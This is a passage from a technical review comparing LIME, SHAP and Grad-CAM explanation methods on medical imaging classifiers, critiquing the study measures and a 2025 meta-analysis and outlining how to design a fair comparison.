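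Da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's AUC and its maps' overlap with the outlines, and concludes that a better classifier may improve the maps more than a better explanation method would. The correlation uses 15 points, one for each combination of method and network, but only three different AUC values. Recalculating it from the published averages gives about 0.50. With every method, networks with higher AUCs had better overlap, but three networks would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The networks also differ in design, so AUC may not be the reason for the better overlap.

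Da Silva also treats agreement between methods as a sign that their maps show what the classifier used. The average Dice score was 0.71 between Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME, and 0.68 between Grad-CAM++ and Deep SHAP. These scores are less impressive given that two random maps that each marked half of every patch would score about 0.50. Plain Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed less with each other (0.62) than Grad-CAM++ did with LIME. The choice of variant can therefore matter more than the choice between methods, and a paper that reports only "Grad-CAM" doesn't tell readers which variant it used.

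### Grad-CAM on brain tumour scans

Plain Grad-CAM did much better in three studies of brain tumours on MRI. *Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME* (Abraham, Palanisamy and Veerapu, 2025) compared maps with radiologists' tumour outlines on 100 scans. Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for integrated gradients, 0.61 for LIME and 0.60 for Deep SHAP. The standard deviations were between 0.10 and 0.14, so Grad-CAM's lead over LIME is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between LIME and Deep SHAP could easily be. The paper does not say how the maps were converted into marked areas, which matters because some thresholds favour Grad-CAM's smooth highlights.

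Blake and colleagues used a larger set of data, from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, and compared the methods on 1,252 slices in which a ResNet-50 had correctly detected a tumour. The average Dice scores were 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.27 for SHAP with Owen values and 0.16 for LIME.

The marked areas were not fully comparable. For Grad-CAM and SHAP, the researchers added the highest-ranked pixels until the classifier detected a tumour from those pixels alone. For LIME, they used the mask the software supplied. LIME's default settings were also poorly suited to these scans.

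Of the three methods, LIME produced masks with the fewest separate regions, averaging 2.4 compared with 9.1 for Grad-CAM and 12.0 for SHAP. Blake and colleagues argue that scattered regions burden clinicians, who would have to check each one. They therefore combined overlap, size and distance from the tumour in a single score, and averaged it over the separate regions. Grad-CAM still scored highest of the three, with 0.41 against 0.33 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME.

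The researchers' own method, ReX, beat all of them with a Dice score of 0.42 and a combined score of 0.55. It may have had an advantage because it searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the classification, and the researchers extracted the masks for Grad-CAM and SHAP in a similar way.

The classifier may have made LIME and SHAP perform worse. Blake and colleagues found that it still labelled 77% of the masked copies RISE produced as having a tumour. If most copies get the same label, they give little information about which regions matter. Grad-CAM does not have this problem because it does not mask any part of the image.

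The third study measured fidelity as well as location. Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues (2026), in *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification*, trained a ResNet-50 on scans that another network had first cleaned of noise. It classified 98.9% of the test images correctly. The researchers then scored the three methods on 24 images each:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
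|---|---|---|---|
| Focus ratio | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.678 |
| Fall in the prediction after deletion | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Alelyani and colleagues interpret the focus ratio as a sign that Grad-CAM concentrated on the tumour. But they do not define the ratio or mention any tumour outlines, so the ratio may only measure how concentrated the map is. They also do not say which SHAP variant they used or how they filled the deleted areas in the deletion test.

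LIME's lead over Grad-CAM on deletion is 0.031. With 24 images, that gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-image differences between the two methods were below about 0.07. The paper doesn't report this variation. It recommends Grad-CAM on the grounds that its maps are more compact and easier to interpret, although LIME had the highest score on the only fidelity measure.

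Grad-CAM does not do well on all brain tumour scans. In the study by Jin and colleagues, its maps overlapped less with the tumours than LIME's or Kernel SHAP's did.

### A chest X-ray comparison with two different winners

In *SHAMSUL*, Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network. Their classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on 223,414 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They compared each method's maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on a separate set of 234 X-rays. LIME and SHAP each used 1,000 samples.

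The researchers judged Grad-CAM the most balanced method on IoU and SHAP the poorest. Grad-CAM's highest average for any finding was 0.234 (enlarged hearts), LIME's was 0.225 (fluid in the lungs) and SHAP's was 0.301 (collapsed lungs). SHAP's figure comes from at most eight X-rays, and the method produced no meaningful overlap for three of the other findings.

The hit rates suggest a different order. The table lists the findings by how well the classifier detected them, from best to worst.

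| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Classifier's AUC | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 67 | 0.91 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 107 | 0.89 | 27.1% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Lung opacity | 126 | 0.87 | 8.9% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 45 | 0.87 | 15.6% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Enlarged heart | 68 | 0.80 | 31.1% | 19.3% | 17.6% |
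| Collapsed lung | 8 | 0.68 | 24.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Widened central chest | 109 | 0.60 | 9.2% | 0% | 16.4% |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 80 | 0.53 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Lung lesion | 1 | 0.53 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consolidation | 33 | 0.51 | 3.1% | 0% | 6.1% |

Averaged over the ten findings, the hit rate is 12% for LIME, 7% for Grad-CAM and 6% for SHAP. LIME scored higher than Grad-CAM on all six findings with an AUC above 0.65, although the difference for fluid in the lungs was negligible. Grad-CAM scored higher only where the classifier performed poorly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60. A classifier that can barely detect atelectasis has probably not learned where it is, so a map that highlights the right place may do so by luck or because of the anatomy.

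The hit rates also call for caution, because Grad-CAM hit 58% of findings in the later study by Chapagai and colleagues, which used the same benchmark and the same type of network. A weak classifier in the study by Alam and colleagues cannot explain the whole difference, since they report a hit rate of zero for fluid around the lungs, which their network detected well.

The researchers may have used a different definition of hit rate. With eight X-rays of collapsed lungs, an ordinary hit rate could only be a multiple of 12.5%, but LIME's is 24.5%. They also attribute LRP's high average of 26% to its maps covering much of the image, which would not help in an ordinary pointing test.

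Alam and colleagues found no relationship between how well the classifier detected a finding and how well the maps located it. This is a reason not to expect a higher AUC to bring better maps in general, though it does not directly contradict da Silva, who compared different networks on a single task.

The researchers also inspected maps for lung opacity and support devices, and considered LIME's the most medically meaningful. No clinician took part in this assessment. On one X-ray, LIME marked a shoulder and an object lying over it as evidence of lung opacity. Some SHAP maps covered almost the whole image.

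### Mammograms and running times

Balve and Hendrix preferred Grad-CAM for mammograms, but judged the maps by eye and calculated no overlap or fidelity score. Their small network classified 77% of the 48 test images correctly, but recognised fewer than half of the eight malignant cases.

Two features of the experiment helped Grad-CAM look precise. The researchers used the known position of each abnormality to crop the mammogram around it, so the lesion filled much more of the picture than it would in a full scan. Their network also shrinks the image much less than most, leaving a grid of 53 × 53 cells in the last convolutional layer, compared with 7 × 7 in a typical network. Grad-CAM could therefore follow the outline of a lesion in more detail than Kernel SHAP could with 100 superpixels. It may not produce such clear maps of round benign lumps and irregular malignant ones with a hospital's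 usual classifier.

The running times are more informative. LIME took 50.5 seconds per image, Kernel SHAP 4.48 and Grad-CAM 0.29. Grad-CAM was also the fastest method in da Silva's study, about 200 times faster than the quickest version of LIME. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while LIME needs the network to classify thousands of altered copies of the image.

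Whether LIME or SHAP runs faster depends on their settings. Kernel SHAP was 11 times faster than LIME on the mammograms, but da Silva's square-grid LIME was faster than Deep SHAP. LIME's running time grows with the number of masks, so using fewer masks can make it look faster in a comparison but also makes its maps noisier.

Speed matters most for pathology, where one slide can yield 10,000 to 50,000 patches. At the speeds da Silva reports, explaining every patch on one graphics processor would take 10 to 50 minutes with Grad-CAM++, 39 to 197 hours with Deep SHAP and 88 to 440 hours with averaged LIME. He suggests running Grad-CAM++ on every patch classified as tumour and using Deep SHAP only for uncertain ones, such as those with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6. He has not tested this in a hospital.

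### The results side by side

The table includes the main measures from each study and the earlier results from Jin and colleagues. The last column compares only LIME, SHAP and the Grad-CAM methods, so it leaves out ReX, LRP and others.

| Study | Images and classifier | LIME and SHAP variants | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva | 2,847 lymph node patches, EfficientNetB3 | Averaged LIME, Deep SHAP | IoU | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.38 (Grad-CAM++ 0.52) | Grad-CAM++ |
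| da Silva | Lymph node patches, average of three networks | Averaged LIME, Deep SHAP | AOPC | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.44 (Grad-CAM++ 0.57) | SHAP |
| Abraham and colleagues | 100 brain MRI scans, DenseNet-169 | LIME, Deep SHAP | IoU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Grad-CAM |
| Blake and colleagues | 1,252 brain MRI slices, ResNet-50 | Default LIME, SHAP with Owen values | Dice | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Grad-CAM |
| Alelyani and colleagues | 24 brain MRI images, ResNet-50 | Not specified | Focus ratio | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 | Grad-CAM |
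| Alelyani and colleagues | The same | Not specified | Fall after deletion | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | LIME |
| Jin and colleagues | Brain MRI with four sequences | LIME, Kernel SHAP | IoU | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | SHAP |
| Jin and colleagues | The same | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Deletion, compared with random removal | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.16 | LIME |
| Alam and colleagues | 234 chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 | LIME, Kernel SHAP | IoU, best finding | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Grad-CAM, judged most balanced |
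| Alam and colleagues | The same | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Hit rate, average of ten findings | 12% | 6% | 7% | LIME |
| Balve and Hendrix | 48 mammograms, small network | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Visual judgement | – | – | – | Grad-CAM |

### What repeats

In all three studies that measured both location and deletion scores, the method with the best location score did not have the best deletion score. This was the most consistent result apart from speed. Da Silva's two rankings were otherwise similar, with a correlation of 0.7 across the five methods, but Jin and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two across 16 methods.

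Plain Grad-CAM also came last of the three methods on every deletion test in the table, but it was only 0.004 behind SHAP in the study by Alelyani and colleagues, so the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The result also depends partly on how the test removes parts of the image. Poolpol and colleagues removed whole patches of breast MRI scans and found Grad-CAM among the best of seven methods, though they did not test LIME or SHAP.

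Grad-CAM's last place on medical deletion tests is not a general property of the method. *DeepFaith* (2025), which introduces a new explanation method, compares that method with LIME, Grad-CAM and others on ordinary photographs, using three networks. Grad-CAM beat LIME on deletion with all three, scoring 0.27, 0.10 and 0.09 against 0.36, 0.23 and 0.17, where lower is better. It lost to LIME on insertion each time, with 0.35, 0.40 and 0.37 against 0.84, 0.59 and 0.56, where higher is better.

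### What explains the reversals

Only a comparison that changes one thing at a time can identify the cause of a reversal. When the same maps rank differently under different measures, the measure is clearly responsible. This happened in da Silva's study, where Grad-CAM++ led on overlap and Deep SHAP led on AOPC, and in *DeepFaith*, where LIME and Grad-CAM swapped places. Yang and colleagues also found a reversal on CT scans of COVID-19 patients. LIME did better than SHAP when only the important regions remained visible, but its maps were less stable. When the image was altered slightly, LIME's maps changed by up to 0.48, compared with 0.37 for SHAP.

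Switching to another variant of the same method can reverse a result even when the data, classifier and measure stay the same. In da Silva's overlap scores, averaged LIME beat Deep SHAP on all three networks but square-grid LIME scored below it on all three, so a study that tested only one of these versions would have reported a clear winner. Similarly, plain Grad-CAM scored below LIME and SHAP, while Grad-CAM++ scored above both.

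There is less evidence on how the data affects the methods' ranking, because few studies ran the same methods on more than one dataset. The most relevant evidence is from chest X-rays, where LIME ranked above Grad-CAM for some X-ray findings and below it for others. But the classifier's accuracy also varied by finding, so either the finding or the accuracy could have changed the ranking.

Reversals between studies are harder to explain. SHAP clearly beat LIME on brain scans in Blake and colleagues' study, but the two were almost level in Abraham and colleagues' study. The studies used different SHAP variants, networks, patients and ways of marking the map, and together these differences had a much larger effect than the choice of method. Grad-CAM's Dice score of 0.33 in the first study is equivalent to an IoU of about 0.20, compared with 0.68 in the second. Within the second study, the best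 and worst of the three methods differed by only 0.08.

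## Pooling fidelity scores across studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average and estimates the average's uncertainty. In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) used this method on 67 studies of medical images and calculated average fidelity scores of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. The margins of error are narrow, but the article doesn't give enough information to establish that the three averages come from comparable tests.

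### Methods and results of the 2025 meta-analysis

Singh and colleagues searched four databases for studies published from January 2019 to December 2024 and found 847 papers. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, which left 142 papers, and reading the full texts reduced these to 67.

The paper defines fidelity as the correlation between a map's scores and the classifier's actual sensitivity to each region. Its method is to record the prediction for the original image, hide the regions the map marks as important, measure how much the prediction changes, and correlate the changes with the scores.

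The table shows the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Images | Studies | LIME | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 23 | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 0.38 (0.34–0.42) |
| Pathology | 19 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) |
| Ophthalmology | 25 | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) |
| All | 67 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) |

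Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that methods based on local approximation describe classifiers more faithfully than gradient-based methods do. SHAP's last place does not fit that explanation, because Kernel SHAP is also a local approximation. With the same patches and fill, it differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the masks, so a gap of 0.43 between the two would be surprising. Many of the studies may have used Deep SHAP or another variant, but the article does not specify which variant they used.

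The researchers acknowledge that the studies measured fidelity in different ways, which made the results hard to compare and may have biased them. They also searched only for papers in English. Journals may prefer studies with good fidelity scores, which would inflate the averages, but this would change the ranking only if it affected some methods more than others.

### Inverse-variance pooling and I²

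A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise studies. The simplest version is

average = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

where yᵢ is the score from study i and sᵢ is its standard error, the typical size of its random error. Suppose one study gives LIME 0.90 with a standard error of 0.02, and another gives it 0.60 with a standard error of 0.06. The first study gets nine times as much weight as the second, and the average is 0.87.

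This version assumes that both studies estimate the same true value and differ only by chance. That is unlikely if they used different classifiers, fills and images. A random-effects model allows the true values to vary from study to study with a standard deviation of τ, and changes the weights to

wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

If τ is 0.15, the two studies have almost equal weight and the average falls to 0.76.

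I² is the share of the variation between studies that comes from differences in their true values rather than from chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here, s is a typical standard error. Singh and colleagues planned to use random effects if I² exceeded 50%. They report that it was above 75% in every comparison but don't give the exact figures.

I² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the studies' true values are. If τ is 0.10 and the typical standard error is 0.058, I² is 75%. If every study tested more images and the standard error fell to 0.02, I² would rise to 96%, although the true values would be no further apart.

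The weights may also be based on the wrong sample sizes. Singh and colleagues say the weights account for sample size, and they list sizes from 847 to 327,680 images or patches. The largest radiology study has 112,120 images, the size of the whole NIH chest X-ray dataset, so these totals probably include images used only to train a classifier. The precision of a fidelity score depends on how many images the researchers made maps for, which can be a tiny fraction of the dataset. Alelyani and colleagues, for example, scored each method on 24 images. If the weights came from dataset sizes, the standard errors would be too small and I² too high.

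### How much a new study could differ

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of the average. It shrinks as studies are added, even if they continue to disagree. Someone who wants to know how LIME will score on another hospital's classifier needs a prediction interval, which also takes the variation between studies into account:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier of about 2 when there are many studies.

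Singh and colleagues mention estimating τ² but do not report the result. A rough calculation is still possible. If k studies have equal weight, then

τ² = I² × k × SE²

Each method's overall average has a confidence interval of ±0.03, and so a standard error of about 0.015. The number of studies behind each average, k, is unknown, so the table gives prediction intervals for several values of k.

| Studies per method | I² | LIME | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
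|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 75% | 0.59–1.03 | 0.32–0.76 | 0.16–0.60 |
| 40 | 75% | 0.64–0.98 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.21–0.55 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.68–0.94 | 0.41–0.67 | 0.25–0.51 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.67–0.95 | 0.40–0.68 | 0.24–0.52 |

When the confidence interval is fixed at its published width, fewer studies give narrower prediction intervals, because 20 studies can produce an average that precise only if their results agree more closely than those of 67 studies would have to. With an I² of 75%, the LIME and Grad-CAM prediction intervals start to overlap at about 23 studies per method.

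A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit of 1.03 shows that the calculation is only approximate. A common remedy is to apply Fisher's transformation before pooling, which converts the correlations to a scale with no upper limit. With 67 studies per method, this gives prediction intervals of about 0.45–0.94 for LIME and 0.29–0.72 for Grad-CAM.

Overlapping intervals mean that Grad-CAM in one study could outscore LIME in another, not that the two methods are equally likely to score higher. If the methods' scores vary independently, even the widest intervals in the table imply that LIME would beat Grad-CAM in about 96% of new studies that tested both, and SHAP in more than 99%. Yet da Silva found Deep SHAP ahead of both versions of LIME on all three removal tests. Those tests did not measure a correlation, so the result doesn't refute these predictions, but it does show that the ranking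 cannot apply to fidelity in general.

### Whether the three averages come from the same studies

The prediction about head-to-head comparisons holds only if the gaps between the averages come from the methods. They could also come from differences between the studies that used each method. A study needed to use only one of the three methods to qualify for the meta-analysis. Singh and colleagues mention that many studies compared several methods, but their results table counts studies by specialty, not by method. The averages for LIME and SHAP could therefore come from largely separate sets of studies.

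Some of the 67 studies may not have measured fidelity, because a study could meet the inclusion criteria with a stability measure or a performance comparison instead.

Figures from *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) illustrate what can go wrong. It compares LIME and SHAP on six classifiers, though not on images, using a fidelity score based on removing each method's highest-ranked features. When the test removed the top three features, LIME scored higher than SHAP on every classifier:

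| Classifier | LIME | SHAP | LIME's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.875 | 0.858 | 0.017 |
| XGBoost | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | 0.984 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| Second random forest | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.009 |
| Second XGBoost | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.006 |
| Second neural network | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.030 |

Suppose one paper had tested only LIME, on the first XGBoost classifier, and another had tested only SHAP, on the second neural network. A meta-analysis that averaged each method's scores separately would put SHAP ahead by 0.325, entirely because of the choice of classifier. The real order is the reverse, and the largest real gap is less than half that size.

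Chance differences between studies tend to cancel out when many studies are pooled, if each method's studies are otherwise similar, but they may not be. For example, Grad-CAM works only on neural networks, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any classifier. Researchers may also use different measures for different methods. If papers on LIME usually report how well its surrogate model fits, and papers on Grad-CAM report something else, LIME could have the highest pooled score because of the measure.

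I² is high, yet the average fidelity scores for radiology, pathology and ophthalmology differ by no more than 0.03 for any method, so the type of image explains very little of the variation between studies. Differences in the measure, the classifier or the settings are more likely explanations, but the article does not break down the results by any of them. Besides specialty, the only breakdown it mentions is by dataset size, which reportedly made no difference.

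Readers cannot easily check these possibilities because the article does not identify the 67 studies. Its reference list has only 38 entries, including statistical software and a regulator's web page. Singh and colleagues say the supplement contains a reporting checklist, the search strategies and a list of excluded studies. They do not mention a list of included studies, but they offer the extracted data on request. Under PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline they followed, reviewers should cite every included study.

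### Discrepancies within the article

Singh and colleagues' description of the fidelity test does not match the rest of their procedure. Hiding regions of an image and recording the change in the prediction requires each study's classifier and images, but they say that two reviewers copied evaluation metrics and other details from the papers onto a standard form. Pooling the published figures would make sense if all the studies had used the same correlation test, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they had not. They may have converted the different measures to correlations, but they describe no such step.

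They cite a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, for the test itself. Judging by its title, that paper is about stability rather than fidelity, so the reference could be a mistake.

Some of the 67 studies also don't seem to meet the stated criteria. Singh and colleagues required each study to compare an interpretable model with a black-box one, and excluded studies that dealt only with segmentation (outlining structures in an image). But in a separate analysis of how much less accurate interpretable models are, they dropped 19 of the 67 for not reporting enough results on both kinds of model, and another six for dealing only with segmentation, which should already have excluded them.

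LIME's published confidence interval has a margin of ±0.03 for all 67 studies, no narrower than the margin for the 23 radiology studies alone. Combining the three specialty averages by inverse variance gives about ±0.02. Rounding cannot explain the difference. A different estimate of τ for the full set might explain it, but the specialty averages are so similar that the effect should be small.

Two statements in the text contradict the results or do not follow from them:

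- Singh and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP achieve "only 30–40% fidelity". This fits SHAP's average of 0.38 but not LIME's 0.81.
- They also write that explanations misrepresent the classifier's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. A correlation does not give a percentage of cases. A correlation of 0.38 could come from maps that are all mediocre, or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. Even subtracting each average from 1 gives 19%, 46% and 62%, which is a different range.

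The ranking may still be right despite these points. LIME computes its scores by hiding regions, so it may well correlate better with the effects of hiding them. But a reader can't tell how much of the 0.27 gap between LIME and Grad-CAM would remain if the same studies had tested both methods in the same way.

### How others have used the numbers

In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) cite the three averages as evidence that LIME has strong local fidelity in radiology. These averages cover all specialties, although those for radiology are almost identical. More importantly, they leave out the high I² and the differences in how the studies measured fidelity, but they do warn that LIME depends on the segmentation and the number of masks.

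Borra and colleagues also report that the stability of explanations in medical imaging can fall by as much as 53% when an image contains 10% noise. This figure appears to come from the same meta-analysis, where it applies only to SHAP in ophthalmology. The correlation between region rankings before and after adding noise was 0.42 in ophthalmology and 0.89 in radiology. Singh and colleagues measure the 11% fall for radiology from a perfect correlation of 1, which would make the fall for ophthalmology 58%. The published 53% matches the relative difference between the two specialties, (0.89 − 0.42)/0.89.

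*Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's March 2026 essay on the ethics of clinical AI, cites a 2025 meta-analysis for the claim that explanation techniques in medical imaging have low fidelity and are inconsistent on noisy images. The description fits the article by Singh and colleagues. If that is the source, the same article has been used as evidence both that LIME is faithful and that explanation methods in general are not. It can be cited for either claim because its table gives LIME 0.81 while its text gives it 30–40%.

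### Reviewers who chose not to pool

Aravindkumar and colleagues started with 1,481 records and ended with 36 studies, whose tasks, classifiers, datasets and outcomes they judged too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. They summarised the findings in words instead, so their review can't estimate how large any difference between the methods is. A pooled estimate, however, might have put a precise number on a comparison that the studies never made.

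A random-effects model would not have solved their problem. It widens the interval around an average to allow for variation, but an average of unlike quantities is still meaningless. Higher is better for some published "fidelity" scores, and lower is better for others. In *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (2026), fidelity is the average predicted probability after important pixels are removed. A score near 0.8 means that the explanation is meaningless, and one near 0.5 means that it found pixels the network needs. SHAP did well in two of the tests, with scores of 0.50 and 0.56. If a reviewer copied these numbers into a table where higher is better, SHAP would look mediocre, and a meaningless explanation would score about the same as LIME's pooled average.

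Reversing a score's sign corrects its direction but doesn't make the quantities comparable. For example, Yang and colleagues measured a fall in probability, while Qureshi and colleagues measured how well the attribution scores add up to the prediction.

### Pooling differences within studies

A sounder meta-analysis would pool differences between methods instead of separate averages. For each study that tested both LIME and Grad-CAM, the quantity to pool is

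dᵢ = LIME's score in study i − Grad-CAM's score in study i

Both scores must come from the same classifier, images and measure. A classifier that is easy to explain raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect. The prediction interval for d then shows whether one method is likely to score higher in a new study. If the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.40, LIME should come out ahead in almost any similar study, but if it runs from −0.10 to 0.50, a new study could favour either method.

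The standard error of the difference depends on how closely the two methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image:

SE(d)² = s_L² + s_G² − 2r × s_L × s_G

Here s_L and s_G are the standard errors for LIME and Grad-CAM, and r is the correlation between their scores on the same images. If both standard errors are 0.02 and r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Without r, a reviewer would have to assume that the scores are independent, which raises the standard error to 0.028 and gives the study about a fifth of its proper weight. Papers that publish only a mean and standard deviation for each method therefore omit the correlation that a meta-analysis needs, which reviewers could calculate if the papers published the scores for each image.

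Da Silva tested three networks on one collection of tissue patches, so counting the results as three studies would exaggerate the independent evidence. The same applies when several research groups use one public dataset. A reviewer can average the results from each dataset before pooling, or use a multilevel model, which separates variation within a dataset from variation between datasets.

Many studies compare only two of the three methods. Network meta-analysis can combine them by adding differences:

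(LIME − Grad-CAM) = (LIME − SHAP) + (SHAP − Grad-CAM)

The method that links the two comparisons must be the same in both. If one set of studies used Kernel SHAP and the other used Deep SHAP, which are different methods, the sum of the two differences has no clear meaning. The studies must also be alike in anything else that affects the differences, such as what replaces the deleted pixels in a deletion test.

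Few studies meet these conditions. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that 63 of 78 studies used an explanation method but only 22 reported any quantitative test of faithfulness. The most common tests, which measure different things, were the pointing test, deletion and insertion, randomising the classifier's weights, and removing pixels and retraining. Only eight of the 78 studies used SHAP or occlusion, and the review's list of methods does not include LIME.

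The small number of suitable studies limits what even a well-designed meta-analysis could conclude. Da Silva, Jin and colleagues, and Alelyani and colleagues all tested LIME, SHAP and plain Grad-CAM with some form of deletion test. LIME's lead over Grad-CAM was 0.09, 0.21 and 0.03, respectively. Grad-CAM came last in all three studies, whereas SHAP came last in Singh and colleagues' averages.

The three deletion scores are not the same measure, so the differences should not really be pooled. If a reviewer pooled them anyway, LIME's average lead would be 0.11, with a prediction interval from about −0.35 to 0.57.

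## Designing and analysing a fair comparison

Suppose a research group wants to know whether LIME or Grad-CAM better describes classifiers that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and includes Kernel SHAP as a third candidate. To compare them fairly, the group has to make most of its decisions before it calculates any scores.

### Stating the claim

The claim "LIME is more faithful than Grad-CAM" is too vague to test. A testable version might be: "On DenseNet-121 and vision transformer classifiers trained on adult chest X-rays from one hospital, tuned LIME has a higher insertion score minus deletion score than tuned Grad-CAM." It specifies the classifiers, the patients, the versions of the methods and the measure, so readers can see which cases the result doesn't cover.

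The group also decides how large a difference would matter. Grad-CAM is much faster, so in this example the group would choose LIME only if it scored at least 0.05 higher. Without such a threshold, a group running a very large study could report a difference of 0.001 as a finding.

### Several networks, each trained several times

A ranking on one network may not hold on another. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, whose medical images came from the public MedMNIST collection, SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but near the bottom on a vision transformer. Grad-CAM ranked fourth on ResNet-50 and first on the transformer. On CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time, ranked first.

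The reason the rankings changed is harder to establish. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two transformers to training, because they describe both as having the same design, but their supplement lists different designs. For medical images, the first transformer was MedViT, a network developed for medicine, so its design could also explain the difference. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train one design in both ways.

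Networks with the same design and training data can produce different maps if they start from different random values. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* included such retrained networks in its tests, and every method failed at least one of its criteria. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method. A study that uses only one trained network can't show whether a method works well for that network design in general or only for that trained copy.

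The group therefore trains a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer five times each, with a different random seed for each run. It aims for similar accuracy in both designs, since a large gap in accuracy could also cause any difference between them.

Before making any maps, the group checks what the classifiers predict. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, ResNet-50 gave essentially every image the same label on two of the medical datasets. On both datasets, all 11 methods scored exactly 0.500 on two of the six measures, so those measures did not affect the ranking.

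### Small training sets and saturated predictions

The amount of training data can affect the scores as well as the maps. *Hallucinating Health* (Sharma, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on between 50 and 1,000 chest X-rays of children aged one to five. It then hid the regions that each map ranked highest and scored faithfulness by the effect on the prediction, with a positive score meaning that the classifier's confidence fell.

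| Training images | Grad-CAM | Gradient SHAP | Classifier's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0064 | −0.0029 | 0.9922 |
| 100 | 0.0269 | −0.0021 | 0.9976 |
| 200 | 0.0028 | −0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful when training data are scarce. The Grad-CAM scores do not support this, because they were higher with 50 images than with 1,000. The researchers also acknowledge that the scores are hard to interpret, because when a classifier is 99.99% confident, hiding part of the lung may barely change the probability, however good the map is.

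Measuring the change in log-odds reduces this problem. For a probability p, the log-odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

If hiding a region lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, the probability falls by only 0.0099, but the log-odds halve, from 9.2 to 4.6. The group in the example keeps probability as its main scale, because that is what a radiologist sees, and also reports log-odds. If the methods rank differently on the two scales, saturation may be the reason.

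Sharma and colleagues attribute the peak at 100 images to randomness in training, but they do not report repeated training runs, which would have shown how large this randomness was. Their comparison of LIME with Gradient SHAP is even weaker because it uses a single X-ray, which the classifier labelled with a confidence of only about 0.24.

### Separating patients and removing duplicates

The group divides its data by patient, so that all of a person's X-rays go into the same set. It uses one set to train the classifiers, another to decide when to stop training, a third to tune the explanation methods and a fourth for the final comparison. If the same patient's X-rays appeared in both the tuning and final sets, a method could score higher because its settings happened to suit that patient's anatomy.

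Duplicates can cause the same problem even when patient IDs differ. A dataset assembled from several public collections may contain the same X-ray twice, cropped or compressed differently. The group searches for near-identical images before splitting the data. It takes the background images for SHAP from the training set.

The final set has 400 X-rays from 100 patients, four from each. The tuning set comes from another 50 patients.

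### Equal tuning and computing cost

A method can score higher because the researchers spent more time tuning it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reduces this risk by selecting settings automatically. For each method that requires choosing a layer, including Grad-CAM, it tries all the available layers and formulas on validation images. It then selects one version with the best average rank on measures of location and another with the best average rank on removal tests.

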